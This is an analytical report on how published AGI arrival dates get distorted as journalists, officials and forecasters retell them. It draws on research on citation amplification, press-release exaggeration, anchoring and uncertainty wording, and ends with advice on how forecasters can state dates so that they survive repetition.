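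Several forecasters had revised their dates that month after METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) collected some of the new forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time* the day before Croxton's article appeared. These forecasts show that the phrase "experts say" can refer to a wide range of views.

| Forecaster | Event | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
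| Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat less than a 50% chance in 2027 |
| Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher | Possible takeover by AI | Within 6 to 12 months |
| Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster | Superintelligence | By 2030 |

The Superhuman AI Researcher is a narrower milestone than superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues define it roughly as the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Such a system might quickly build a superintelligent one, but that is a further prediction. Even in August, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group changed its forecast largely because METR's estimate implied that AI was speeding up research five months earlier than in *AI 2027*.

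Of the four, only Patel gives a date for superintelligence itself, and it is three years later than the headline's earliest date. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence has a substantial chance of arriving in 2027, and that anyone who gives it almost no chance is clearly mistaken. But he counts an AI that can fully automate AI research as a form of superintelligence, and he worries that people are starting to treat 2027 as the expected date rather than a possibility. He also notes that many skeptics remain. The headline is therefore defensible as a statement of what some experts consider possible, but a reader who overlooked "may" would take it as a forecast that most of these people did not make.

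The government technology site Nextgov also ran Croxton's article under the same headline. Mowshowitz advises anyone making plans to prepare for superintelligence in 2027 and to have a plan that still works if it takes longer.

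## How the dates changed in retelling, compared across the cases

People who repeat AGI dates have changed the forecast's milestone, its probability, the condition attached to it, who made it, or when it was made. The table compares 14 such changes. "Nearer" means the retelling gives an earlier date, a harder milestone for the same date, or more confidence than the original. "Later" means the opposite.

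| Date and source | What the original dated | What changed | Who changed it first | AGI seems | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 to 1978, attributed to Minsky | Perhaps nothing, since Minsky denied the quotation | The whole forecast | A magazine journalist | Nearer | Minsky wrote a rebuttal, but a later study apparently still counted the article as an expert prediction |
| 1980, Simon | Machines able to do any work a man can do | Date of the statement, from 1960 to 1965 | Later writers | Later | Muehlhauser published one in 2016 |
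| 2045, Kurzweil | A billionfold expansion of human intelligence | Milestone | Magazines | Later | None known |
| 2040, Müller and Bostrom | A 50% chance that machines can do most professions | Milestone | The survey's authors | Nearer | None known |
| 2047, AI Impacts | A 50% chance that machines can do every task | A second result, 2116 for every occupation, dropped out | Scholars citing the survey | Nearer | Adamczewski pointed out the omission |
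| 2050, LEAP panel | A 50% chance, if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists | Condition | The panel's organizers | Nearer | None known |
| 2030, LEAP panel | The share of panelists who would call progress rapid | A share of votes became a probability | The panel's organizers | Unclear | The organizers corrected their report within weeks |
| 2026, Metaculus | One system passing a list of tests | Milestone | A news headline | Nearer | None known |
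| 2027, *AI 2027* | One of the likeliest years for superhuman AI | Probability | The scenario's authors, in the title | Nearer | The authors added a paragraph about their uncertainty |
| 2034, AI Futures Project | Superintelligence, using Lifland's inputs | Forecaster, and the kind of date | Newspapers | Later | The authors listed the errors, but an article repeated 2034 nine months later |
| 2026, von der Leyen | AI approaching human reasoning | Milestone | Journalists | Nearer | The Commission denied predicting human-level AI |
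| 2050, von der Leyen | A forecast the Commission had given up | It became a current scientific consensus | Someone summarizing a news report | Later | None known |
| 2026, Amodei | "Powerful AI", as an early possibility | Probability | Amodei's company, Anthropic | Nearer | None known |
| By January 2029, Buchanan | Extraordinarily capable AI, "quite likely" | Milestone and probability | A podcast title | Nearer | None known |

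### What people changed

The milestone changed most often, in five of the 14 cases. The year stayed the same each time, which makes the change hard to notice. The effect depends on whether the new milestone is harder or easier to reach than the original. When a headline turned Metaculus's list of tests into human-like AI, readers had reason to expect more by the same year. They had reason to expect less by 2045 when magazines replaced Kurzweil's milestone for that year with one he expects much sooner.

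Turning a probability into a prediction can mislead in both directions. Someone who hears only that AGI will come in 2047 will be too sure both that it will have arrived by then and that it won't arrive much earlier. The title *AI 2027* gives only a year, but in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author suggests treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means roughly a one-in-five chance that events move at least that fast.

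Dropping a condition has a more predictable effect. It makes AGI seem nearer, because the condition usually rules out something that would delay or prevent AGI, such as a war or a deliberate slowdown.

Attributing the view of one person or a few people to a larger group doesn't change the year, but it makes the date seem more widely accepted. Von der Leyen did this when she used "we" for the view of a few executives and a professor. It can also hide disagreement within the group. TechCentral.ie reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s. That matched Lifland's median at the time, but Kokotajlo's was late 2029.

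People can also keep repeating a date after it has been revised. They were still repeating the 2034 date after the group had twice moved its forecasts earlier, although the usual worry is that people will keep repeating a forecast that has proved too early. Reprints make outdated dates harder to correct. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* is a reprint of the Guardian's story, so any correction would have to reach both newspapers.

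Finally, a retelling can come back as new evidence, as when the Centre for Future Generations cited von der Leyen's forecast to the Commission.

### Who made the changes, and in which direction

Journalists made the first change in six of the 14 cases, and forecasters or their own organizations did in five. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes one reason for the forecasters' changes. He says vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to think through. A detailed story needs a year, which people then repeat without the other details.

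Retelling made AGI seem nearer in nine of these cases and further away in four, and in one the effect is unclear. The four changes that made it seem further away all came from people other than the forecasters. Of the five changes that began with forecasters, four made AGI seem nearer. Forecasters may simplify in the direction that attracts readers, though five cases are far too few to establish that.

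The same mistake can have opposite effects. Taking 2027 as the date the scenario's authors expected first made AGI seem nearer, then later made their change of forecast look like a much longer delay.

Corrections worked best where the forecasters controlled the document. LEAP's organizers could rewrite their report, and AI Futures Project could change its foreword and website. Neither controlled the newspaper articles that reported the delay to 2034, and it is unclear whether any of them has been revised.

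### How claims gain authority through citation

Researchers in other fields have measured similar changes. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced the belief that beta amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. He found 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations for their statements about it. Four of the papers with original data supported the claim and six weakened or contradicted it, but the four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to these ten.

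Most of the apparent support came from papers with no data of their own. If paper A cites B and B cites C, there are three citation paths: A to B, B to C, and A to C by way of B. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Four review articles by one research group appeared in 95% of all paths. Greenberg calls this growth in paths without data "amplification".

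He also found that later papers had presented earlier guesses as facts. One paper had suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later one cited it to state, without qualification, that the deposits come first. Of the 37 citations for this point, nine led to papers that didn't discuss it. Greenberg then obtained nine successful grant proposals that relied on the broader claim, and eight contained distortions of these kinds. He studied how the belief spread and did no experiments on whether it was true.

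A newer study, *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025), applies his method to two popular numbers, which makes it a closer match for AGI dates. It examined 3,693 documents connected with the claims that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and uses 70% of the fresh water that people withdraw. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for these numbers contained original data. Between 60% and 80% of citation paths ended in a document that had no data or didn't include the number.

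Some of the changes also happen to AGI dates. One document gave 40% and cited a source that had said 40% to 45%. Other documents confused water withdrawn with water consumed, much as writers substitute one AI milestone for another. The earliest source Puy and colleagues could find for the 40% was itself a forecast of how much of the grain supply would have to come from irrigation in 2000. That forecast probably did little to spread the number, since only one document in the network cites it.

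Puy and colleagues also found that repetition made the claims they studied sound firmer only slightly more often than it made them sound weaker. About 9% of citation paths turned an uncertain claim into a firm one, and about 8% did the reverse.

### Exaggeration that starts in the press release

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues asked whether journalists or universities were responsible for exaggerated health news in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014). They collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the original papers, and 668 news stories. They counted a press release or story as exaggerated if its claims went further than the paper's.

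| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the press release did | News that exaggerated when the press release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice than the paper gave | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger claim of cause than the paper made from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Results from animals or cells applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

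Most of the exaggeration was therefore already there when journalists received the story. The study was observational, so some of the link could arise because press officers and journalists are tempted to exaggerate the same findings. But the differences are large, and they fit the AGI cases where the first mistake was in a forecaster's own title or summary.

Exaggerated press releases were not clearly more likely to get news coverage. Of those that overstated a causal claim, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

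Publicizing the problem may have helped a little. According to *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, the share of press releases with overstated causal claims fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after Sumner and colleagues published their study. The fall might have had other causes. Exaggeration in the news fell less, and that change was not statistically significant.

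### What people leave out when they pass on a forecast

*The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) describes the experiment closest to the retelling of AGI dates. Participants heard recorded predictions about house prices in an American city and a retailer's revenue. Some speakers sounded well informed and confident, while others were hesitant or cited poor sources. The participants then recorded voice messages passing on what they had heard, and could earn a bonus for doing so faithfully. Other people listened to either an original recording or a retelling.

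Switching from a low forecast to a high one moved listeners' beliefs about what the speaker had predicted by 1.37 standard deviations when they heard the original and by 0.88 when they heard a retelling, a loss of about a third. For beliefs about how reliable the prediction was, the effect fell by about 90%, from 1.18 to 0.12. Only about a third of the retellings mentioned reliability. The main results were the same when the original forecasts gave a number and a percentage for confidence, as many AGI forecasts do.

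People remembered how reliable the speaker was when asked, but mostly didn't think of it while recording unless they were reminded. Showing a reminder on the screen while they recorded removed the difference between the two losses.

Retelling made weak forecasts seem stronger and strong ones weaker, with no average gain in how reliable they sounded, until listeners could hardly tell them apart. If the same happens with AGI dates, a survey of 2,778 researchers and the two-word prediction "AGI 2027" could become similarly influential.

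The more people a message passes through, the more of its information is lost. For *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) set up 15 chains of up to ten people. They gave the first person in each chain media articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, and each person then told the next about it. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Three reached the end, all distorted, along with two that people had added on the way.

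Retelling preserved the speakers' attitudes better than the facts. People who thought triclosan was dangerous tended to drop the reassuring statements and add to the alarming ones, and people who thought it was safe tended to do the opposite. This may help explain why AGI dates move both earlier and later. Someone who already expects AGI soon may repeat only the earliest year of a forecast, while a skeptic may remember only that the forecasters pushed their date back.

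### When AI systems do the retelling

Language models now do some of this summarizing and rewriting, and they lose qualifications too. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had a Google model retell a short invented news article in chains of 100 steps, asking it each time to share the important parts. On average, about nine of the 26 details survived. The name of the city always survived and 35% of the dates did, but half of the hedges were gone after about one step. An AGI forecast retold this way could easily lose a word like "may" even if its year survived.

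Two studies appear to disagree about whether models make claims sound more certain. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the stated certainty as to lower it. One Anthropic model raised it in 20% of the medical examples after one rewrite and in 40% after five. But Ghafouri and Ferrara started with ten versions of a text, from very hesitant to absolutely certain, and found that all ten moved toward moderate confidence.

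The two studies' results are compatible if most of the scientific and medical sentences originally expressed less than moderate confidence. In that case, models would tend to make a hedged AGI forecast more confident and tone down a boast that AGI has arrived. Neither study tested AGI forecasts, and both used models that are no longer the most capable.

### What carries over to AGI dates

The concept of amplification applies well to AGI dates, because many articles and speeches about AGI trace back to a few forecasts. But amplification is harder to measure here than in scholarly work, because scholars usually cite their sources, while von der Leyen named none in her speech. Puy and colleagues found that policy documents rarely cited a source for the irrigation numbers either.

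Another difference is that Greenberg could check whether a chain of citations ended in experimental data, while a chain of AGI retellings ends, at best, in a forecast. The forecast may rest on measurements, such as the length of tasks AI can complete, but nobody can measure an arrival date in advance.

None of these studies tested what happens when a source revises a claim, which AGI forecasters often do. Puy and colleagues came closest by examining the United Nations database that writers most often cite for the irrigation numbers. Nearly all its figures on irrigated grain were estimates carried over unchanged since 1995, so even people who cited the right source were repeating old information.

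The experiments could also make retelling look worse than it is in ordinary life. Graeber and colleagues hid the names of the city and the retailer so that participants couldn't look them up, whereas anyone who doubts an AGI date can search for the original. On the other hand, their participants could earn money for retelling faithfully, while a headline writer also has to attract readers and fit the space.

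The 14 cases can't show how common any of these changes is, because the table includes only cases where someone changed something. Sumner and colleagues could calculate rates because they started with every relevant press release from the universities they studied and included the accurate ones. For AGI dates, the nearest equivalent is Adamczewski's small check of publications that cited the 2023 survey. A better count would start from one forecast and collect everything published about it in a fixed period, including accurate retellings.

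## Whether a published date shifts what the public and legislators expect

Someone who reads a forecast of AGI by 2027 and then starts saying "AGI by 2027" may have been anchored, meaning swayed by the number itself. They may instead have sensibly changed their mind because they thought the forecaster knew more than they did. Or they may have already expected AGI soon and picked a forecast that agreed with them. They would say the same thing in each case, but these tests could tell the cases apart.

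| What a researcher could do | Anchoring | Learning from the forecast | Citing a convenient date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an estimate before and after showing the date | Estimate moves | Estimate moves | Estimate stays the same |
| Draw the year at random and say so | Estimate still moves | Estimate stays the same | Estimate stays the same |
| Reveal that the forecaster has a poor record | Estimate changes little | Estimate moves back | Estimate stays the same, but the person cites someone else |

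Nobody seems to have run the ideal experiment, which would randomly vary both the predicted year of AGI and the source of the prediction. The available evidence includes general experiments on anchoring, one experiment that varied the arrival date of advanced AI, and forecasters' accounts of why they changed their minds.

### Anchoring in the laboratory

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, then asked the participants to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. A 55-point difference between two meaningless numbers therefore moved the median estimate by 20 points, or 36% of the difference. Paying participants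 for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Anchoring also replicated in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, a project in which laboratories repeated studies of 13 psychological effects with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. The LessWrong post *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* compiled the raw answers.

| Question | Low number | High number | Average answer after low number | Average answer after high number |
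|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population of Chicago | More than 200,000 | Less than 5 million | 1.03 million | 3.00 million |
| Babies born per day in the US | More than 100 | Less than 50,000 | 3,200 | 26,700 |
| Height of Mount Everest | More than 2,000 feet | Less than 45,500 feet | 11,800 feet | 34,500 feet |
| San Francisco to New York | More than 1,500 miles | Less than 6,000 miles | 2,850 miles | 3,990 miles |

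These gaps are large, though smaller than in the original study, where the averages for Chicago were 600,000 and 5.05 million. Part of the effect may have been learning rather than anchoring, because the laboratories truthfully told participants either that Chicago had more than 200,000 people or that it had fewer than 5 million. Someone who knew little about Chicago could reasonably have taken either number as a hint.

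The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results and reports an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. If two groups differ by that much, a random person shown a high number gives a higher answer than a random person shown a low number about 72% of the time. The effect stayed large after a correction for unpublished studies, but it was weaker or absent when people saw a number without comparing anything to it.

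That exception matters for AGI dates because most people who see "2027" in a headline don't consider whether AGI will arrive before or after that year. A pollster who asks them that question may anchor their estimates more than the headline did.

Anchoring is also less reliable for preferences than for factual estimates. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes inconsistent results for the prices people are willing to pay. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reviews 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept and notes that later studies found weaker effects than earlier ones. Support for an AI law is more like a preference than a factual estimate, so an arbitrary date is more likely to change people's estimates of when AGI will arrive than the policies they want.

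### Percentages and odds

The form of a question can change forecasts far more than any of these anchors did. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn's chance of becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 15 million.

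| | Asked for a percentage | Asked for odds, with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The institute had changed two things at once. The examples may have acted as anchors, or people may have wanted to say "very unlikely" and picked a number that sounds unlikely on each scale. Either way, many of these people can't have had a settled probability in mind. Experts who have thought about the risk for years might give steadier answers, but this comparison involved only the public.

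There is no comparable result for AGI dates, but asking AI researchers the same question in different forms shifted their dates by decades. A survey measuring the influence of a published date therefore has to keep its wording the same throughout, or the wording could affect answers more than the date does.

### An experiment with 2026, 2030 and 2060

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether an earlier date worries people more. They surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024 and randomly divided them into four groups, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to arrive in a given year, either 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group, and that it could replace workers from software engineers to nurses. The fourth read no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate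 their own job and other people's, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reproduces the study's abstract, which reports that shorter timelines did not increase either concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Reading any of the three forecasts did raise concern about unemployment from technology but did not change policy preferences.

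Only the 2060 group was significantly more worried about losing jobs than the group given no date. The researchers suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a warning of imminent disruption. That would fit learning better than anchoring, since people who are learning should discount a forecast they find implausible. But the study did not test credibility, and with several groups and questions, one significant difference could be due to chance.

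UC Merced's article also says that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious", which is hard to reconcile with the abstract. Anyone who repeated only that claim would present a null result as weak evidence that near dates alarm the public.

The published summaries do not give effect sizes, but the study was large enough that any effect it missed was probably small. With four equal groups of 610 people each, it had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between any two groups. It would almost certainly have detected a difference as large as the average anchoring effect, but it could easily have missed a very small one.

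The dates also had little influence on when people expected job losses. The earliest and latest dates were 34 years apart, so an effect as strong as the one in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment would have separated the estimates of the groups given those dates by about 12 years. The comparison is rough because Menon and Zhang gave people a date for AI and then asked about jobs, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's number and question were about the same quantity.

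This was a single experiment in which people read one short text about job loss. Hearing the same date for months from people they trust, or reading a forecast about AI escaping human control, might affect them more. The study also could not track how individuals' views change over time, a limitation noted in the paper.

Using AI may change policy views more than reading a date does. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK. Those who used generative AI became more supportive of progressive social policies, even though they felt no more at risk from AI and became more positive about it.

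### When the public expects AGI

Polls differ on whether the public expects AGI earlier or later than experts do. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 1,026 people in Sweden about six possible developments. Only 28.4% expected AGI, and most of them thought it was more than 20 years away, while 82.6% expected medical breakthroughs from AI.

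Americans gave much earlier dates in an older poll. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that the public expected AGI within five years, sooner than the dates from experts or prediction markets. However, the poll did not define AGI, so some respondents may have been thinking of a better chatbot. GovAI's 2019 report *High-level machine intelligence*, which covers another American survey, also describes a public that expected advanced AI earlier than researchers did. Respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering gave somewhat later dates than other respondents, but still earlier dates than the researchers. GovAI doubted that different definitions could explain the whole gap between the public and researchers.

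In more recent surveys with specific milestones, the public expects slower progress than experts. In spring 2026, LEAP asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that on LEAP's questions about AI's capabilities, the public agreed with experts in 9% of cases, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time.

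None of these polls can show whether a published date changed anyone's mind. That would require asking similar people the same question before and after a date became widely known. The closest example in Stanford HAI's report is an Ipsos poll on whether AI will replace people's current jobs within five years. In both 2024 and 2025, 11% called this very likely and 56% called it not likely. Between the two polls, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* and Amodei gave his Davos forecast. Most respondents had probably heard of neither, and the countries in the poll vary from year to year. Still, if near dates for AGI had strongly influenced the public, these answers should have changed.

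### Nine months on the LEAP panel

LEAP asked its members in summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how much AI would affect society by 2040. They divided 100% among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by impact. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the average expected level in each survey for people who answered both.

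| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The average change among superforecasters was equivalent to moving 39 percentage points of probability up one level, for example from an impact like that of credit cards to one like that of electricity. Individual participants moved in both directions, with 15% raising their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowering it by more than one.

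Sarma and colleagues think a repeated panel like this may help separate real changes of opinion from noise. But it can't easily show why opinions changed, because everyone was exposed to the same news.

The best-known published dates don't obviously explain why the forecasters revised upward. Over roughly the same nine months, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later and then earlier again, a net change of only half a year. The forecasters also had a good reason to revise upward that didn't depend on anyone else's date. *Assessing near term accuracy in the existential risk*, a report on an earlier forecasting tournament, checked 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Raising a forecast after a mistake like that is a reasonable response to events, though published dates may also have had some influence.

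### How forecasters use company leaders' remarks

LEAP's members also explain their forecasts in writing, which gives some evidence of what influenced them. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Experts typically gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, but a quarter of them gave at least 50% by 2030.

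According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), those with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 remark by Hassabis that DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half", and treated it as strong evidence. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk. One of them cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who thought AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

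The remark may have raised the forecasts of people who heard it, or people who already expected rapid progress may have remembered it because it supported their view. Distinguishing these explanations would require the same people's forecasts from before the remark, which LEAP does not have.

A more informative account comes from the superforecaster Dan Mayland, who calls Hassabis's remark the biggest factor in his forecast in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He says he asked himself whether Hassabis was exaggerating and how much to value his opinion. He gave only a 2% chance by 2027 because the prize rules require a solution to be published and then to stand for at least two years. His forecast for 2030 was 40%, about twice the panel's median. Mayland was learning rather than anchoring, since he weighed the source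 and combined its claim with other evidence. But his account is a recollection, and people don't always know what influenced them.

Mayland was right to take the remark seriously. Press reports had suggested that Hassabis meant the Navier–Stokes problem, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* dates its solution to September 8, 2026. That was about 20 months after the remark and only slightly later than Hassabis had predicted. However, OpenAI solved it, not DeepMind. Still, one success is little evidence of how reliable company leaders' forecasts are in general.

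Murphy and colleagues report that most of the LEAP expert panel rejected the AI labs' predictions of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Experts may give more weight to a company leader's remark about a specific project that the company is working on.

### Why Lifland changed his dates

Forecasters also influence one another. In the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts, Lifland gave the reasons he could remember for each change in his median date for AGI.

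| When | Change in median | Reasons Lifland gives |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 2060 to 2050 | AI had improved much faster than he expected on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2050 to 2038 | Probably faster progress, such as GPT-4, and perhaps another researcher's revised forecast |
| Mid-2024 | 2038 to 2035 | Partly "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines" |
| December 2024 | 2035 to 2032 | Early results from his group's model, and higher scores than expected on AI research tasks |
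| April 2025 | 2032 to 2031 | Further results from the model |
| July 2025 | 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2033 to 2035 | Early results from the new model |

Lifland's median moved 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025. He links only one three-year change to the people he spent time with, and he had forgotten exactly why he made it. Even that change may have been reasonable, because people with shorter timelines could have shown him good arguments. However, in 2021 he had deliberately discounted the views of people who work on AI and AI safety because he thought they were biased toward short timelines or selected for having them. If he was right, spending more time with them exposed him to a one-sided sample of opinion.

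Kokotajlo's explanation for changing his forecast shows how hard it is to distinguish learning from agreeing with a convenient argument. He credited Lifland and Jurkovic's research for moving his forecast to 2028, but added that it had probably convinced him because recent events, such as slower gains from training larger models, had already changed his intuitions.

Published forecasts can also have a lasting influence, as Kurzweil's argument did on Legg. But someone who copies only the year cannot tell when the argument behind it fails.

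### Legislators

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AGI date changes what legislators expect or how they vote. Researchers have surveyed American local officials about AI's effects and regulation before and after ChatGPT came out. These surveys can show whether officials' opinions changed, but they can't isolate the effect of a published date.

Speeches and laws are even weaker evidence, because they rarely show what a politician believed before hearing the forecast. Von der Leyen may have come to expect human-like reasoning in 2026 because of what company leaders said, or she may have already wanted a more flexible budget and found a forecast that supported it. The same two explanations could apply to American officials who cite dates.

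A published date could also influence legislators through voters. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* argues that if people expect AGI within five years, policymakers should expect more public support for AI laws. Menon and Zhang's experiment is evidence against this, at least for policies on job loss, because people who read an earlier date were no more likely to support them.

Researchers could test how a forecast affects legislators by sending their offices briefings that are identical except for the forecast year and its source. They could then ask the legislators when they expect AGI and which bills they support. Legislators might respond differently from the public, since they have staff who can check a forecast and more reason to quote one that helps their case.

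## How forecasters can state a date so that it survives repetition

Forecasters can't control how people repeat their dates, but they choose the words that journalists and officials start from. In five of the 14 cases compared earlier, a forecaster or the forecaster's organization made the first change. Here are seven things forecasters could do to prevent such changes.

| Remedy | Change it could prevent | Evidence that it works |
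|---|---|---|
| Put the milestone and probability in the same sentence as the year | Even odds become a prediction, or a narrow milestone becomes AGI | Experiments on probabilities, none on milestones |
| Give a range as well as a year | The year sounds exact | Experiments on readers' trust |
| Label the median date and the modal year | A newspaper compares one with the other | No experiments |
| Include any condition in the main figure | "If AGI arrives" disappears | No experiments |
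| Choose a title that matches the forecast | Readers take the title as the forecast | Studies of press releases |
| Date each forecast and publish the old ones | An outdated forecast passes for a current one | A few news articles |
| Supply a short sentence for people to quote | Someone else shortens the forecast badly | No experiments |

The experiments tested people who read a number but didn't test people who passed it on. This is a serious gap, because most people who retold predictions in voice messages left out how reliable the predictions were. Reminding them to mention reliability helped, so forecasters could ask anyone who quotes the year to quote the probability too.

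### A probability beside the year

When AI Futures Project listed the press's mistakes in January 2026, a reader suggested that forecasters use a fixed set of words for probabilities. Some large organizations already do, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, and the US intelligence agencies. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reproduces the intelligence agencies' scale.

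| Term | IPCC | US intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 20% to 45% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 55% to 80% |
| Very likely | Over 90% | 80% to 95% |

An 85% chance of AGI by some year would be "likely" on the first scale and "very likely" on the second.

Most readers don't know either scale. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study in 17 languages with almost 11,000 responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability the authors had in mind. In every sample, their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Putting the numbers in the sentence doubled the share of correct answers for the most extreme terms.

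The placement of the numbers matters. For *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports in one of four formats and asked what probability the authors meant.

| Where readers could find the numbers | Best guesses within the official range |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 64% |
| In a box that appeared when they pointed at the term | 65% |
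| In brackets after the term | 82% |

Only 47% of the people given a link to the table opened it. Wintle and colleagues also asked people for a lowest and highest probability. These ranges overlapped with the official ones by 66% when the numbers were in brackets and by 32% when no numbers were given. Mandel and Irwin objected that this measure lowered people's scores for giving a narrower range inside the official one. On their fairer measure, the figures were 82% and 51%, so brackets still worked best.

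*AI 2027* put its medians in a supplement, which is much like putting a table behind a link. A definition of AGI on a separate page probably has the same problem, though these experiments tested only probabilities.

Even experts disagree about what words like "likely" mean. In a study from Scotland, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean a 50% chance or less, possibly because even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche seems high to them. When Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher would "likely" arrive in 2027, readers could have read that as anything from slightly better than even odds to near certainty.

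### A range around the year

Forecasters may worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with four online experiments on 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, people read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range, and others also read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

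On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Only the vague sentence lowered trust significantly. In the BBC experiment, 1,531 readers of a real article saw different versions of the unemployment rate. Those who read "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered the figure slightly less certain than those who saw only 3.9%, but they trusted it and the statisticians about as much.

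Adding the word "estimated" to a number did not make study participants see it as uncertain, so writing "an estimated 2030" would probably do little. In one experiment, replacing a number with a range reduced people's trust in the figure, but adding the range after the number did not. Forecasters should probably give the central year followed by the range, not the range alone.

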